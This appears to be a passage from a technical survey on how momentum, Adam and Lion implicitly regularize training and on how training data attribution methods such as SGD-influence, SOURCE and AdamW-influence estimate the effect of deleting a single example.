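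$$\theta_{t+1} \approx \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{1-\mu}\nabla L - \frac{\eta^2\mu}{(1-\mu)^3}H\nabla L.$$

Since $H\nabla L$ is half the gradient of $\|\nabla L\|^2$, this is a step of ordinary gradient descent, with learning rate $\frac{\eta}{1-\mu}$, on the loss

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\eta\mu}{2(1-\mu)^2}\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2.$$

At $\mu = 0.9$ the coefficient of the penalty is $45\eta$. It is positive because, in directions where the loss curves upwards, the older gradients in the sum are larger than the current one. They therefore move the parameters further in those directions than the current gradient would, towards places where the gradient is small.

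We can check the approximation by training on example A alone, whose loss is $\frac12(\theta-1)^2$. At a learning rate of 0.001 and $\mu = 0.9$, each momentum step eventually closes 1.11% of the remaining distance to the minimum. Gradient descent at the matching learning rate of 0.01 closes 1.00%, or 1.09% with the penalty added. The approximation holds only in a narrow range. Once the learning rate times the curvature exceeds about 0.0026, momentum with $\mu = 0.9$ overshoots the minimum and oscillates around it, which no small correction to gradient descent can reproduce.

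Cattaneo and Shigida prove that the error of a single step is of order $\eta^3$, and that the error accumulated over a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$ is of order $\eta^2$. They assume that the update and its first two derivatives are bounded and that the influence of old parameters fades fast enough. The constants in these bounds do not depend on the learning rate but do depend on the decay rates, so a longer memory requires a smaller learning rate for the same accuracy.

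### Nineteen times the penalty

The step without memory is still a discrete step, so gradient descent's own penalty comes on top of the memory term. At a learning rate of $\frac{\eta}{1-\mu}$ that penalty has the coefficient $\frac{\eta}{4(1-\mu)}$, and the two add up to

$$\frac{\eta}{4(1-\mu)} + \frac{\eta\mu}{2(1-\mu)^2} = \frac{\eta}{4(1-\mu)}\cdot\frac{1+\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

Momentum therefore multiplies the penalty by $\frac{1+\mu}{1-\mu}$ relative to gradient descent at the same effective learning rate, a factor of 19 at $\mu = 0.9$. Here the finite steps contribute $2.5\eta$ and the memory contributes $45\eta$. At the same nominal $\eta$, however, the ratio is 190, because momentum also takes steps ten times as long.

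The squared norm expands into dot products between all pairs of example gradients, as it did for gradient descent. Removing example $z_i$ from a large data set removes approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\ell(\theta, z_i) + 95\eta\; g_i\cdot\nabla L\Big]$$

from the modified loss at $\mu = 0.9$, whereas gradient descent at the same effective learning rate has $5\eta$ in place of $95\eta$. An example with a large gradient has a large effect on this term, and the direction of the effect depends on whether the gradient agrees with the rest of the data.

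For training in batches, Cattaneo and Shigida average the correction over all orders of the batches, which adds a further term:

$$\frac{\eta\mu}{2(1-\mu)(1+\mu)}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L_k - \nabla L\|^2.$$

When averaged over reshuffles of the past batches, the modified loss penalizes disagreement between batches, with a coefficient of about $2.4\eta$ at $\mu = 0.9$. However, this average holds the current parameters fixed, whereas in a real run they depend on those past batches. If the losses are quadratic and each batch is an independent random draw, the gradient of a batch is a linear function of parameters that do not depend on that batch. The parameters averaged over many runs then follow full-batch momentum exactly, with no penalty on noise, even though the average at fixed parameters still contains one.

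If each example occurs once per epoch, one can instead extend the epoch calculation of Smith and colleagues to momentum. Apart from effects at the start and end of the epoch, this leaves a noise penalty of $\frac{\eta}{4(1-\mu)}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L_k - \nabla L\|^2$, the same as for SGD at the same effective learning rate. On this calculation, the memory strengthens only the penalty on the total gradient. With batches of one example and $\mu = 0.9$, removing $z_i$ then removes

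$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\ell(\theta, z_i) + 90\eta\; g_i\cdot\nabla L + 2.5\eta\,\|g_i\|^2\Big].$$

SGD at the same effective learning rate has only the first and last of these terms. Momentum therefore makes the penalty depend again on whether an example agrees with the rest of the data, a dependence that small batches had removed. A mislabelled example whose gradient opposes the majority raises the penalty under SGD but may lower it under momentum. The last term dominates once $\|g_i\|^2$ exceeds $36\,|g_i\cdot\nabla L|$, which can happen when single-example gradients are much larger than their average.

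### Adam rewards large gradients

If all the past gradients were equal to the current one, Adam's preconditioner would reduce the gradient to its sign, +1 or −1 for each parameter. Memory matters because the past gradients were different. For full-batch AdamW with a negligible $\epsilon$, Cattaneo and Shigida obtain the step

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\nabla\tilde L(\theta_t)}{|\nabla L(\theta_t)|},$$

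where the division is separate for each parameter. Without weight decay, the modified loss is

$$\tilde L(\theta) = L(\theta) + \eta\,(a_1 - a_2)\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|_1, \qquad a_k = \frac{\beta_k}{1-\beta_k}.$$

The one-norm $\|\nabla L\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Weight decay adds a term with the same coefficient times $\lambda$, which is usually much smaller.

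The numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the average ages, in steps, of the gradients in the first and second moments. At the default settings, they are 9 and 999. While a gradient is shrinking, both moments contain older, larger values. Larger values in the numerator lengthen the step, as in momentum, while those in the denominator shorten it. The gradients in the denominator are much older on average, so the shortening effect is larger, and the coefficient is $9 - 999 = -990$. The modified loss is $L - 990\eta\|\nabla L\|_1$, which is lower where gradients are larger.

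This is the opposite of what gradient descent and momentum do, and Cattaneo and Shigida call it anti-regularization. They use this name because the one-norm of the gradient is a measure of sharpness, approximating how much the loss can rise when every parameter moves a little. Many researchers associate flat regions of the loss with better generalization, although the evidence for the link is mixed.

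Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, had already derived a modified equation for Adam with the same coefficient. Unlike momentum, full-batch Adam needs no extra term for its finite steps when $\epsilon$ is negligible, because the signs of the gradient's components stay the same along a short step. They also simulated Adam on a two-parameter loss whose minima form a curve, as in Barrett and Dherin's model. Raising $\beta_2$ moved Adam's path towards regions with a larger gradient one-norm, and raising $\beta_1$ had the opposite effect. A larger learning rate moved the path towards larger norms when $\beta_2$ exceeded $\beta_1$, and towards smaller ones when $\beta_1$ was well above $\beta_2$.

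The number 990 is specific to the default settings. Developers of large language models often set $\beta_2$ to 0.95 because it makes training more stable. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the average ages are then 9 and 19 steps, and the coefficient is $-10\eta$. This term can therefore differ about a hundredfold between two runs that both use Adam.

### The sign depends on the stage of training

The coefficient also changes during training, because the second moment includes no old gradients early on. In Cattaneo and colleagues' formula for a finite number of steps, the coefficient at the default settings is about $-40\eta$ after 100 steps and approaches $-990\eta$ only after several thousand.

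Late in training, gradients may become small enough for the stabilizing constant $\epsilon$ to matter. Cattaneo and colleagues place $\epsilon$ inside the square root, and for parameter $j$ their correction has the coefficient

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left[\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1} - \frac{1+\beta_2}{1-\beta_2}\cdot\frac{(\partial_j L)^2}{(\partial_j L)^2+\epsilon}\right].$$

When the gradient is large compared with $\sqrt\epsilon$, the last fraction is close to 1 and the bracket is negative. At the default decay rates, the bracket becomes positive once the gradient falls below about a tenth of $\sqrt\epsilon$. When all gradients are far below $\sqrt\epsilon$, the denominator is nearly constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum, including the penalty on the squared norm and its factor of 19. In the original Adam, which adds $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ outside the square root, gradients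 have to be even smaller for this to happen.

The predicted size of the effect is also doubtful at ordinary learning rates. At $\eta = 0.001$, the coefficient $-990\eta$ is almost −1, too large to treat as a small correction. The modified loss would then push the parameter away from the minimum of example A's loss whenever the parameter came within 0.99 of that minimum. Real Adam does not do this, because its denominator can shorten a step but cannot reverse it. The approximation is credible only where the gradient changes little over the thousand or so steps that the second moment averages over.

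Cattaneo and colleagues acknowledge that the constant in their error bound grows without limit as $\epsilon$ goes to zero, and that their assumption of bounded derivatives may fail for large-batch training, where curvature can become very large. They avoided decay rates that were far apart in their experiments because such rates make the loss spike at irregular intervals, and a smooth path is then unlikely to describe the run. The theory is therefore better evidence for the direction of Adam's memory effect than for its size.

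### How an example enters Adam's term

Write $s$ for the vector of signs of the total gradient $\nabla L$, and $H_i$ for the Hessian of example $z_i$'s loss. The gradient of the one-norm is

$$\nabla\|\nabla L\|_1 = Hs = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i s.$$

Each example contributes its own Hessian times the signs of the total gradient. Its gradient affects the sum only if it is large enough to change one of those signs. For the squared norm, the corresponding expression is $H\nabla L$, so an example contributes through both its Hessian in $H$ and its gradient in $\nabla L$.

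Removing an example can weaken the one-norm term while strengthening the squared-norm term. At $\theta = 0$, examples A and B have gradients of −1 and 4 and curvatures of 1 and 4, so the average loss has a gradient of 1.5 and a curvature of 2.5. Dropping A from the average without rescaling makes both 2. The one-norm's gradient $Hs$ falls from 2.5 to 2, because A's curvature is gone and the sign is still positive. The squared norm's term $H\nabla L$ rises from 3.75 to 4, because A's gradient no longer cancels part of B's.

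Gradient sizes still matter in Adam, because the update divides $\nabla\tilde L$ by $|\nabla L|$. Dropping A raises that denominator from 1.5 to 2, so the correction to the step shrinks by 40%, rather than the 20% expected from the change in the one-norm alone. The main part of the step is the sign of the gradient, which doesn't change. In full-batch Adam, to leading order, a single example affects only the parameters where removing it would flip the sign of the total gradient. On these parameters, the gradients from the rest of the data nearly cancel out.

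### Lion has almost no memory term

Lion, an optimizer discovered by evolutionary search, mixes the current gradient with a running average of past ones and takes the sign of the result, so every parameter moves by the same amount (apart from weight decay). Lion's updates depend on past gradients, as momentum's do, but Cattaneo and Shigida find that Lion's memory correction nearly vanishes.

The reason is that a small change in the mixture does not change its sign unless the mixture is close to zero. Their method requires smooth updates, so they replace the sign with a smooth function that has a small constant $\varepsilon$. The correction for parameter $j$ then contains the factor

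$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\big((\partial_j L)^2+\varepsilon\big)^{3/2}},$$

which is tiny wherever the gradient is much larger than $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Adam differs because its numerator and denominator remember different stretches of the past, and the mismatch changes the length of the step even when no sign changes. If $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, the average ages are equal and Adam's memory term disappears as well.

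Cattaneo and Shigida suggest that the absence of anti-regularization may partly explain why Lion has generalized better than AdamW on a number of tasks. This absence also means that an example's influence under full-batch Lion has practically no curvature term $H_i s$, and the size of its gradient matters only if the gradient helps decide a sign.

### Small batches reverse the effect

Full-batch training is rare, and noise from small batches can reverse Adam's memory term. In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) remove the memory as before, expand the correction to second order in the noise, and average it over all orders of the data. This gives the full-batch term plus five noise terms. They neglect two of the noise terms because their coefficients are small, and argue that a third has no consistent effect on sharpness.

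The remaining two depend on how large the noise is relative to the total gradient. Cattaneo and Shigida summarize this with the simple noise scale,

$$\mathcal{B} = \frac{\frac1n\sum_i\|g_i-\nabla L\|^2}{\|\nabla L\|^2},$$

and assume that the ratio is about the same for every parameter. If the data set is much larger than a batch, the strength of the noise terms depends only on $r = \mathcal{B}/b$, where $b$ is the batch size. Their full coefficient is long, but when $\beta_2$ is close to 1, and much closer than $\beta_1$, it simplifies to roughly

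$$\eta\left[(1-r)\,\frac{\beta_1}{1-\beta_1} - (1-2r)\,\frac{1}{1-\beta_2}\right].$$

The factor $1-2r$ changes sign when the batch is twice the noise scale, and $1-r$ when the two are equal. At the default decay rates, the term's coefficient is about $-790\eta$ for a batch ten times the noise scale, which still rewards large gradients, and about $+1000\eta$ for a batch equal to the noise scale, which penalizes them.

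This predicts that, with $\beta_1$ fixed at 0.9, a higher $\beta_2$ should favour flat regions when batches are smaller than about $2\mathcal{B}$ and work against them when batches are larger. With $\beta_2$ fixed at 0.999, a higher $\beta_1$ should work against flat regions when batches are smaller than about $\mathcal{B}$ and favour them when batches are larger. The defaults of 0.9 and 0.999 therefore suit small batches. For large batches, Cattaneo and Shigida recommend setting the two rates equal and high, for example both at 0.999.

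They tested the first prediction by training Transformer-XL, a language model, on the small WikiText-2 data set until it overfitted. For each setting they recorded the best perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on held-out text. Larger values of $\beta_2$ mostly helped at small batch sizes and hurt at large ones. At a learning rate of 0.001, the best $\beta_2$ was 0.972 for batches of 128 and 256, but 0.848 for batches of 4,096 and above, with some unevenness in between. They tried no value below 0.848, so the true optimum for large batches may be lower. Tuning $\beta_2$ improved perplexity by 3–6% at this learning rate, and by up to 13% across all their settings.

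The second prediction also broadly held: $\beta_1 = 0.9$ was close to the best choice for small batches, and values of $\beta_1$ nearer to $\beta_2$ did better for large batches. Later experiments compared sharpness and validation loss directly. One set used a Transformer-XL with about 55 million parameters at batch sizes of 64 and 4,096, and another trained a Llama 3 model with about 280 million parameters on a single pass through 25 billion tokens, with batches of 64 and 1,024 sequences. Cattaneo and Shigida report that the results in both settings support the predicted directions.

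The agreement is encouraging, since the full-batch theory alone would have predicted the wrong direction for small batches. But the agreement does not confirm the mechanism in detail. Cattaneo and Shigida claim only to predict directions, and earlier empirical work had already recommended a higher $\beta_2$ for small batches on other grounds. The calculation also averages over past batches at fixed parameters, the same step that produced a doubtful noise term for momentum. The momentum result does not show whether a similar cancellation would weaken Adam's noise terms, which would need a separate calculation.

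If the noise terms are right, batch size also affects which examples Adam's memory term depends on. For parameter $j$, the relative noise is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(g_{i,j}-\partial_j L)^2}{(\partial_j L)^2},$$

where $g_{i,j}$ is the gradient of example $i$ on that parameter. Gradient sizes, which the full-batch one-norm mostly ignores, enter here as squares. Suppose that the average gradient on a parameter is 0.01. An example with a gradient of 1 there contributes about 9,800 to the sum, and one with a gradient of 0.02 contributes 1. Unusual examples could therefore dominate the memory term in small-batch training, while in full-batch training an example's curvature matters more. The formula is least reliable for exactly these examples, however, because the expansion assumes that the noise is small relative to the total gradient.

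## Theory: following one example through the optimizer's memory

A modified loss describes where an optimizer tends to go, usually averaged over many batch orders, and does not give the effect of one example in one run. The trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect measures this, but replaying the run without each example in turn takes far too much compute. The methods below instead estimate how the gap between the actual run and such a replay would change during training.

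### SGD: one push and a product of matrices

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, called this gap SGD-influence, and later papers use the name for their estimate of it. Suppose that example $z$ occurs at step $s$. The two runs are identical up to that point. Deleting $z$ from the batch, while still dividing by the batch size $b$, opens a gap of

$$\delta_{s+1} = \theta'_{s+1} - \theta_{s+1} = \frac{\eta_s}{b}\,\nabla\ell(\theta_s, z).$$

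So far nothing is approximate. From the next step on, both runs process the same batches, but at slightly different parameters, so their gradients differ by about $H_t\delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch loss. Each step therefore turns the gap into

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t,$$

and at the end of training

$$\delta_T \approx (I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\;\frac{\eta_s}{b}\,\nabla\ell(\theta_s, z).$$

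The dot product of $\delta_T$ with the query's gradient $\nabla\ell(\theta_T, z')$ estimates the change in the query's loss. Along a direction with curvature $\kappa$, the gap shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\kappa$ per step, as any other error would, so about 37% of it is left after 100 steps if $\eta\kappa = 0.01$. Along directions where the loss curves downwards, the gap grows.

TracIn has none of these factors. In the two-copy model from the first section, the early copy has a gradient of −1 and a learning rate of 0.5, so deleting it opens a gap of −0.5. The late copy's step, with curvature 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, shrinks the gap to −0.45. This matches the actual gap exactly, since $\theta$ ends at 0.55 with the early copy and at 0.10 without it. Multiplying by the query's final gradient, also −0.45, gives an estimated effect of 0.203. The true effect is 0.304, and TracIn's score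 is 0.5. The estimate of 0.203 is too low because it uses a straight-line approximation to the query's loss across the whole gap. This error matters much less when one example among millions moves the parameters only slightly.

Multiplying out the product for each example separately would be slow. Hara and colleagues start from the query's gradient instead and work backwards:

$$w_{T-1} = \nabla\ell(\theta_T, z'), \qquad w_{t-1} = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,w_t.$$

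The score of any example in batch $t$ is then $\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,w_t\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z)$, so a single backward sweep scores the whole training set for one query. If an example occurs in several epochs, its scores add up. Software can calculate the product $H_t w_t$ directly as the derivative of a dot product, so the sweep never builds the matrix $H_t$. But it needs the parameters at every step, which takes a lot of storage for a large model.

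### SOURCE: segments in place of steps

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, a method that needs only a handful of checkpoints. SOURCE divides training into a few segments. Within a segment of $K$ steps, it assumes that the Hessians and the gradients of $z$ have constant means, $\bar H$ and $\bar g$, and vary independently from step to step. It also replaces the learning rate with its mean $\bar\eta$. SOURCE estimates the effect averaged over random batches, not the effect in one particular run.

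Under these assumptions the product of matrices becomes a power of one matrix, and the contributions of all the steps in a segment form a geometric series:

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\bar\eta\,(I-\bar\eta\bar H)^j\,\bar g = \frac1n\Big[I-(I-\bar\eta\bar H)^K\Big]\bar H^{-1}\bar g \approx \frac1n\Big[I-e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}\Big]\bar H^{-1}\bar g.$$

Each later segment multiplies the result by its own $e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}$, which erases most of what lies in steep directions.

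Along a direction with curvature $\kappa$, the formula multiplies the gradient by $(1-e^{-\bar\eta K\kappa})/\kappa$. With 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the multiplier for $\kappa = 1$ is almost exactly 1, the same as the influence function's $1/\kappa$. For $\kappa = 0.01$ it is 9.5, compared with 100 for the influence function and 10 for a plain sum of learning rates, as in TracIn. SOURCE therefore agrees with the influence function in directions where training has had time to converge and with TracIn in directions where it has not. However, SOURCE cannot distinguish an early example from a late one within a segment.

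For Adam, Bae and colleagues multiply each gradient by a preconditioner $\bar P$ that stays fixed within a segment:

$$\frac1n\Big[I-(I-\bar\eta\bar P\bar H)^K\Big]\bar H^{-1}\bar g.$$

In steep directions, this approaches $\frac1n\bar H^{-1}\bar g$ after many steps, and the preconditioner drops out. In flat directions, it is about $\frac1n\bar\eta K\bar P\bar g$, so the preconditioner directly scales the example's influence. If this formula is right, the preconditioner changes an example's influence mainly where training has not converged. But the formula treats $\bar P$ as fixed, while in Adam the deleted example helped to determine it. The spike example below shows how much that can matter.

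### Momentum delivers a gradient in instalments

Heavy-ball momentum adds a second quantity to follow, because deleting $z$ changes the running sum $u_s$ as well as the parameters. Write $\delta^u$ for the gap in the running sum. At step $s$ it is $-\frac1b\nabla\ell(\theta_s,z)$, and the gap in the parameters is the same as under SGD. Afterwards the two gaps evolve together:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\delta_{t+1}\\ \delta^u_{t}\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} I-\eta_tH_t & -\eta_t\mu I\\ H_t & \mu I\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\delta_{t}\\ \delta^u_{t-1}\end{pmatrix}.$$

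*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses this matrix, with an extra term for weight decay, to estimate the effect of whole training stages. Because of the lower right entry, a single example keeps changing the parameters through the running sum after its own step.

Without curvature, an example used $k$ steps from the end, counting its own step, has delivered a fraction $1-\mu^k$ of its eventual push when training stops. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, that fraction is a tenth for an example in the last step, about half for one in the seventh-last, and about 90% for one in the 22nd-last. Sweeney derives these fractions as weights for each step, along with similar weights for AdamW with a fixed preconditioner, which fall from 0.815 at the start of a 16-step window to 0.100 at its end. Under SGD without momentum, every step has the same weight.

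This truncation works against the usual advantage of late examples, whose push is weakened by fewer later steps. On a loss with curvature 1, with a learning rate of 0.001 and $\mu = 0.9$, a gradient changes the final parameters most when it arrives 26 steps before the end. Its effect is then 8.4 times that of the same gradient in the last step. If another stage of training follows with an empty optimizer state, the part of the push that has not yet been applied is lost.

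### AdamW: the deletion has to enter at the gradient

Under SGD, deleting an example from a batch has the same effect as adding $\frac{\eta_s}{b}\nabla\ell(\theta_s,z)$ to the parameters after the step. This is not true under AdamW, because the deletion also changes both of the optimizer's moments. Deng and colleagues therefore remove the example from the batch gradient, use the update rule to calculate how the moments and parameters change, and call the resulting estimate AdamW-influence.

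Write $q = \frac1b\nabla\ell(\theta_s,z)$ for the example's share of the batch gradient, and suppose that training removes only a fraction $\alpha$ of it:

$$g_s(\alpha) = g_s - \alpha q.$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is the actual run, and at $\alpha=1$ the example is gone. The method calculates how fast everything changes at $\alpha=0$ and extrapolates to $\alpha = 1$. A dot marks such a rate of change, and products of vectors are separate for each parameter. Since the two runs agree before step $s$, the moments change by

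$$\dot m_s = -(1-\beta_1)\,q, \qquad \dot v_s = -2(1-\beta_2)\,g_s\,q.$$

The parameter step depends on both moments. Its sensitivities to them are the diagonal matrices

$$P_t = \frac{\eta_t}{1-\beta_1^t}\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}\right), \qquad Q_t = \frac{\eta_t}{1-\beta_2^t}\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{2\sqrt{\hat v_t}\,(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon)^2}\right),$$

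and the first change in the parameters is

$$\dot\theta_{s+1} = -P_s\dot m_s + Q_s\dot v_s = \underbrace{(1-\beta_1)P_s\,q}_{\text{through } m}\; -\; \underbrace{2(1-\beta_2)\,Q_s\,g_s\,q}_{\text{through } v}.$$

The first channel takes away the example's own push, as in momentum. The second changes the length of the step. If $q$ and $g_s$ have the same sign, deleting the example lowers $v$, and the parameter moves further in whatever direction $\hat m$ points. The two channels oppose each other when the example, the batch and the first moment all agree in sign. (The corresponding formula in Deng and colleagues' appendix lacks the factors $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$, but their algorithm includes them.)

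At every later step the batch is the same in both runs, so the gradient changes only because the parameters have changed, by $\dot g_t = H_t\dot\theta_t$. AdamW's update rules then give

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot m_t &= (1-\beta_1)\,\dot g_t + \beta_1\dot m_{t-1},\\
\dot v_t &= 2(1-\beta_2)\,G_t\,\dot g_t + \beta_2\dot v_{t-1},\\
\dot\theta_{t+1} &= (1-\eta_t\lambda)\dot\theta_t - P_t\dot m_t + Q_t\dot v_t,
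\end{aligned}$$

where $G_t$ is the diagonal matrix with entries $g_t$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. Stack the three changes into a joint state $Z_t = (\dot\theta_t, \dot m_{t-1}, \dot v_{t-1})$. Then $Z_{t+1} = A_tZ_t$, with

$$A_t = \begin{pmatrix} (1-\eta_t\lambda)I - E_tH_t & -\beta_1P_t & \beta_2Q_t\\ (1-\beta_1)H_t & \beta_1I & 0\\ 2(1-\beta_2)G_tH_t & 0 & \beta_2I\end{pmatrix}, \qquad E_t = (1-\beta_1)P_t - 2(1-\beta_2)Q_tG_t.$$

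The first column describes how a change in the parameters feeds back through curvature. The other two columns describe how changes stored in the moments keep moving the parameters as those changes fade. Removing the second moment and the preconditioner reduces the matrix to the one for momentum, and also setting $\beta_1=0$ reduces it to $I-\eta_tH_t$.

Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, derive the same system for a disturbance to a whole batch. On quadratic test problems, they disturbed the parameters, the first moment and the second moment one at a time, and the responses peaked about 6, 16 and 26 steps later, respectively. Dropping the moments from the calculation can therefore make it inaccurate. Guo (2026), in *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions*, dropped them for a small image network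 and could no longer predict its response accurately, even over short stretches of training.

### The backward sweep and its cost

As with SGD, working backwards avoids a separate calculation for each example. Define a matrix $W_t$ that converts a joint state before step $t$ into a change in the final parameters:

$$W_T = [\,I\;\;0\;\;0\,], \qquad W_t = W_{t+1}A_t.$$

The estimated effect of deleting $z$ at step $s$ is then $W_{s+1}Z_{s+1}$. $W_T$ contains zeros because the final moments have no effect on the finished model's behaviour. This gives a vector of parameter changes for each example. The dot product of that vector with any query's gradient gives the example's score for that query, so new queries do not need a new sweep.

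Deng and colleagues replace the Hessian of each batch with an average of outer products of gradients, $\frac1b\sum_{z\in B_t}\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z)\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z)^\top$, as Wang and colleagues had done for SGD. The sweep then needs only gradients and the recorded optimizer states. For a model with $p$ parameters, $W_t$ has $p$ rows and $3p$ columns, compared with $p$ columns for SGD, so working memory and computation triple. The vector stored for each example still has length $p$. Even with a million parameters, $W_t$ would have three trillion entries, so both methods have to reduce the number of dimensions.

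For SGD, a random projection does this well. It multiplies every gradient by a random matrix with few rows, which nearly preserves the dot products between gradients, and the SGD sweep uses only those dot products. AdamW's sweep must also divide each parameter's entry by that parameter's own $\sqrt{\hat v}$. Suppose $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is 1 for one parameter and 0.01 for another, and the projection keeps only the sum of their two gradients. Dividing that sum by a single number can't rescale both gradients correctly. Deng and colleagues instead pick a random subset of the parameters, run the whole calculation on these alone, and average the scores over several subsets. This keeps the separate rescaling but ignores the curvature that links the chosen parameters to the rest. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, they used ten subsets of 256 parameters each.

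Another line of work avoids both the outer products and the subsets. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) differentiates the final loss through the actual training steps. It replays stretches of training to recover the states it needs, so storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. *MAGIC* (2025) uses such derivatives for data attribution. They are exact to first order, but every query requires a forward and a backward pass through all of training.

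### A large gradient can hold back later examples

The channel through $v$ is easiest to see in a single-parameter case, which none of these papers works through. Suppose that each batch contains one example, the loss has no curvature, and every example has a gradient of 0.01. AdamW has run without weight decay for long enough that $m = 0.01$ and $v = 0.0001$, so each step moves the parameter by one learning rate.

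The first case is a slightly unusual example with a gradient of 0.011. Its effect on $m$ adds movement of about 0.1 times the learning rate, spread over the next few dozen steps. Its effect on $v$ removes about the same amount, spread over several thousand steps. To first order the two effects cancel exactly, which fits the earlier result that full-batch Adam responds to an example mainly where the example can flip the sign of the total gradient.

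Now let one example have a gradient of 1. It raises $m$ by 0.099, and the extra first moment adds up to 0.99 as it fades. It also raises $v$ from 0.0001 to 0.0011, so the denominator $\sqrt v$ goes from 0.01 to 0.033. The spike therefore adds about $0.99/0.033 = 30$ learning rates of movement through $m$. But the next ordinary example, with its gradient of 0.01, now moves the parameter by only 0.3 learning rates. The steps lengthen again as $v$ decays, and the total shortfall is

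$$\sum_{k\ge0}\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c\,\beta_2^k}}\right) \approx \frac{2}{|\ln\beta_2|}\,\ln\frac{1+\sqrt{1+c}}{2}, \qquad c = (1-\beta_2)\,\frac{1^2-0.01^2}{0.01^2}.$$

With $\beta_2=0.999$, $c$ is about 10 and the shortfall is about 1,540 times the learning rate. Under SGD, the spike would move the parameter a hundred times as far as an ordinary example does, without reducing how far the other examples move it.

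At a $\beta_2$ of 0.95, the slowdown is deeper and much shorter:

| $\beta_2$ | Added through $m$ (learning rates) | Taken from later examples (learning rates) | First ordinary step after the spike | Steps until ordinary steps are back to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 30 | 1,540 | 30% of normal | about 3,750 |
| 0.95 | 6 | 96 | 5% of normal | about 150 |

The sign of the spike's total effect depends on when training stops. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a spike in roughly the last 40 steps moves the parameter forward on balance, and an earlier one holds it back. A formula with a fixed preconditioner, such as SOURCE's version for Adam, would include only the push through $m$ and so get the sign wrong for all but the latest spikes. A spike of −1 would push the parameter backwards through $m$ but still reduce the contribution of later examples by the same 1,540, because $v$ depends on the squared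 gradient.

The model learns less from the later examples, but the leave-one-out effect attributes the whole slowdown to the spike. In practice the spike usually does less harm, because an example in a batch of 100 would need a gradient of about 99 to produce the same spike, and a model that still has time to converge can recover from the slowdown.

### Where the estimates go wrong

All these methods treat a complete deletion as infinitesimal. Suppose that the deletion returns the gradient at the spike from 1 to 0.01, so $q = 0.99$. The first-order formula predicts that $v$ falls by $2(1-\beta_2)g_sq$, or about 0.0020 at $\beta_2 = 0.999$. But $v$ was only 0.0011, so the predicted second moment is negative, which is impossible. Liu and Li's analysis includes the quadratic term that this formula omits. The term has size $(1-\beta_2)q^2$ and here cancels about half of the predicted fall.

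In this case the first-order formula is still reasonably accurate at $\beta_2=0.999$. The deletion would restore about 1,510 learning rates of movement, and the formula predicts 1,380. At $\beta_2=0.95$ it predicts 37, but the true figure is 91. A lower learning rate would not improve either estimate, because every movement in the example would shrink in proportion.

Further errors arise at each later step, and these do depend on the learning rate. Deng and colleagues estimate the error that step $t$ adds to parameter $i$ as

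$$\frac{\eta_t}{\hat v_{t,i}}\Big(\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}\;\|\dot\theta_t\|^2 + \dot g_{t,i}^{\,2}\Big),$$

up to a constant factor, where $\dot g_{t,i}$ is the change in that parameter's gradient. The first term arises because curvature itself changes as the parameters move, and SGD has a similar one. The second is specific to Adam and its relatives, and comes from the squared gradient in $v$. The parameter change $\dot\theta_t$ is itself roughly proportional to the learning rate, so each step's error grows with about the cube of the learning rate while the effect being estimated grows only in proportion. The errors then accumulate over all the steps that remain.

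Deng and colleagues measured the true errors on two small image classifiers by replaying training with individual examples removed. The errors were larger at higher learning rates and smaller when the deleted example appeared later in training. Across examples, the sum of the estimated errors had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the measured errors. Once the formula matched the optimizer, most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation of the parameter change. Optimizer mismatch accounted for a larger share of the total error at low learning rates and near the end of training, so using the right optimizer's formula helps most where the first-order approximation is good.

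Using outer products in place of the true curvature adds another error. In the two-copy model, the late copy's loss has a curvature of 1, but its gradient at that step is −0.5, so the outer product is 0.25. With that value, the gap left by the early copy would appear to shrink by 2.5% in the late step, when it actually shrinks by 10%. Outer products also never give negative curvature, so they miss the directions in which the loss makes a gap grow.

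Kinks in a network's activation function can also make first-order estimates less accurate. Many networks use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and whose slope jumps at zero. A small change in the parameters can push some of the function's inputs across zero, and a formula based on slopes does not account for the jump. In a smooth network, halving a disturbance should cut the first-order error to a quarter. Liu and Li found this at every horizon up to 12 steps in a network without kinks. In a ReLU network it held after one step, but by the twelfth step halving the disturbance only about halved the error.

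Existing guarantees are weak over long runs. Without assuming the loss is convex, Hara and colleagues prove an error bound for SGD that grows exponentially with the product of learning rate, maximum curvature and number of steps. For strongly convex losses, their bound shrinks over time but is always larger than the effect being estimated, so it cannot guarantee that an estimate even has the right sign.

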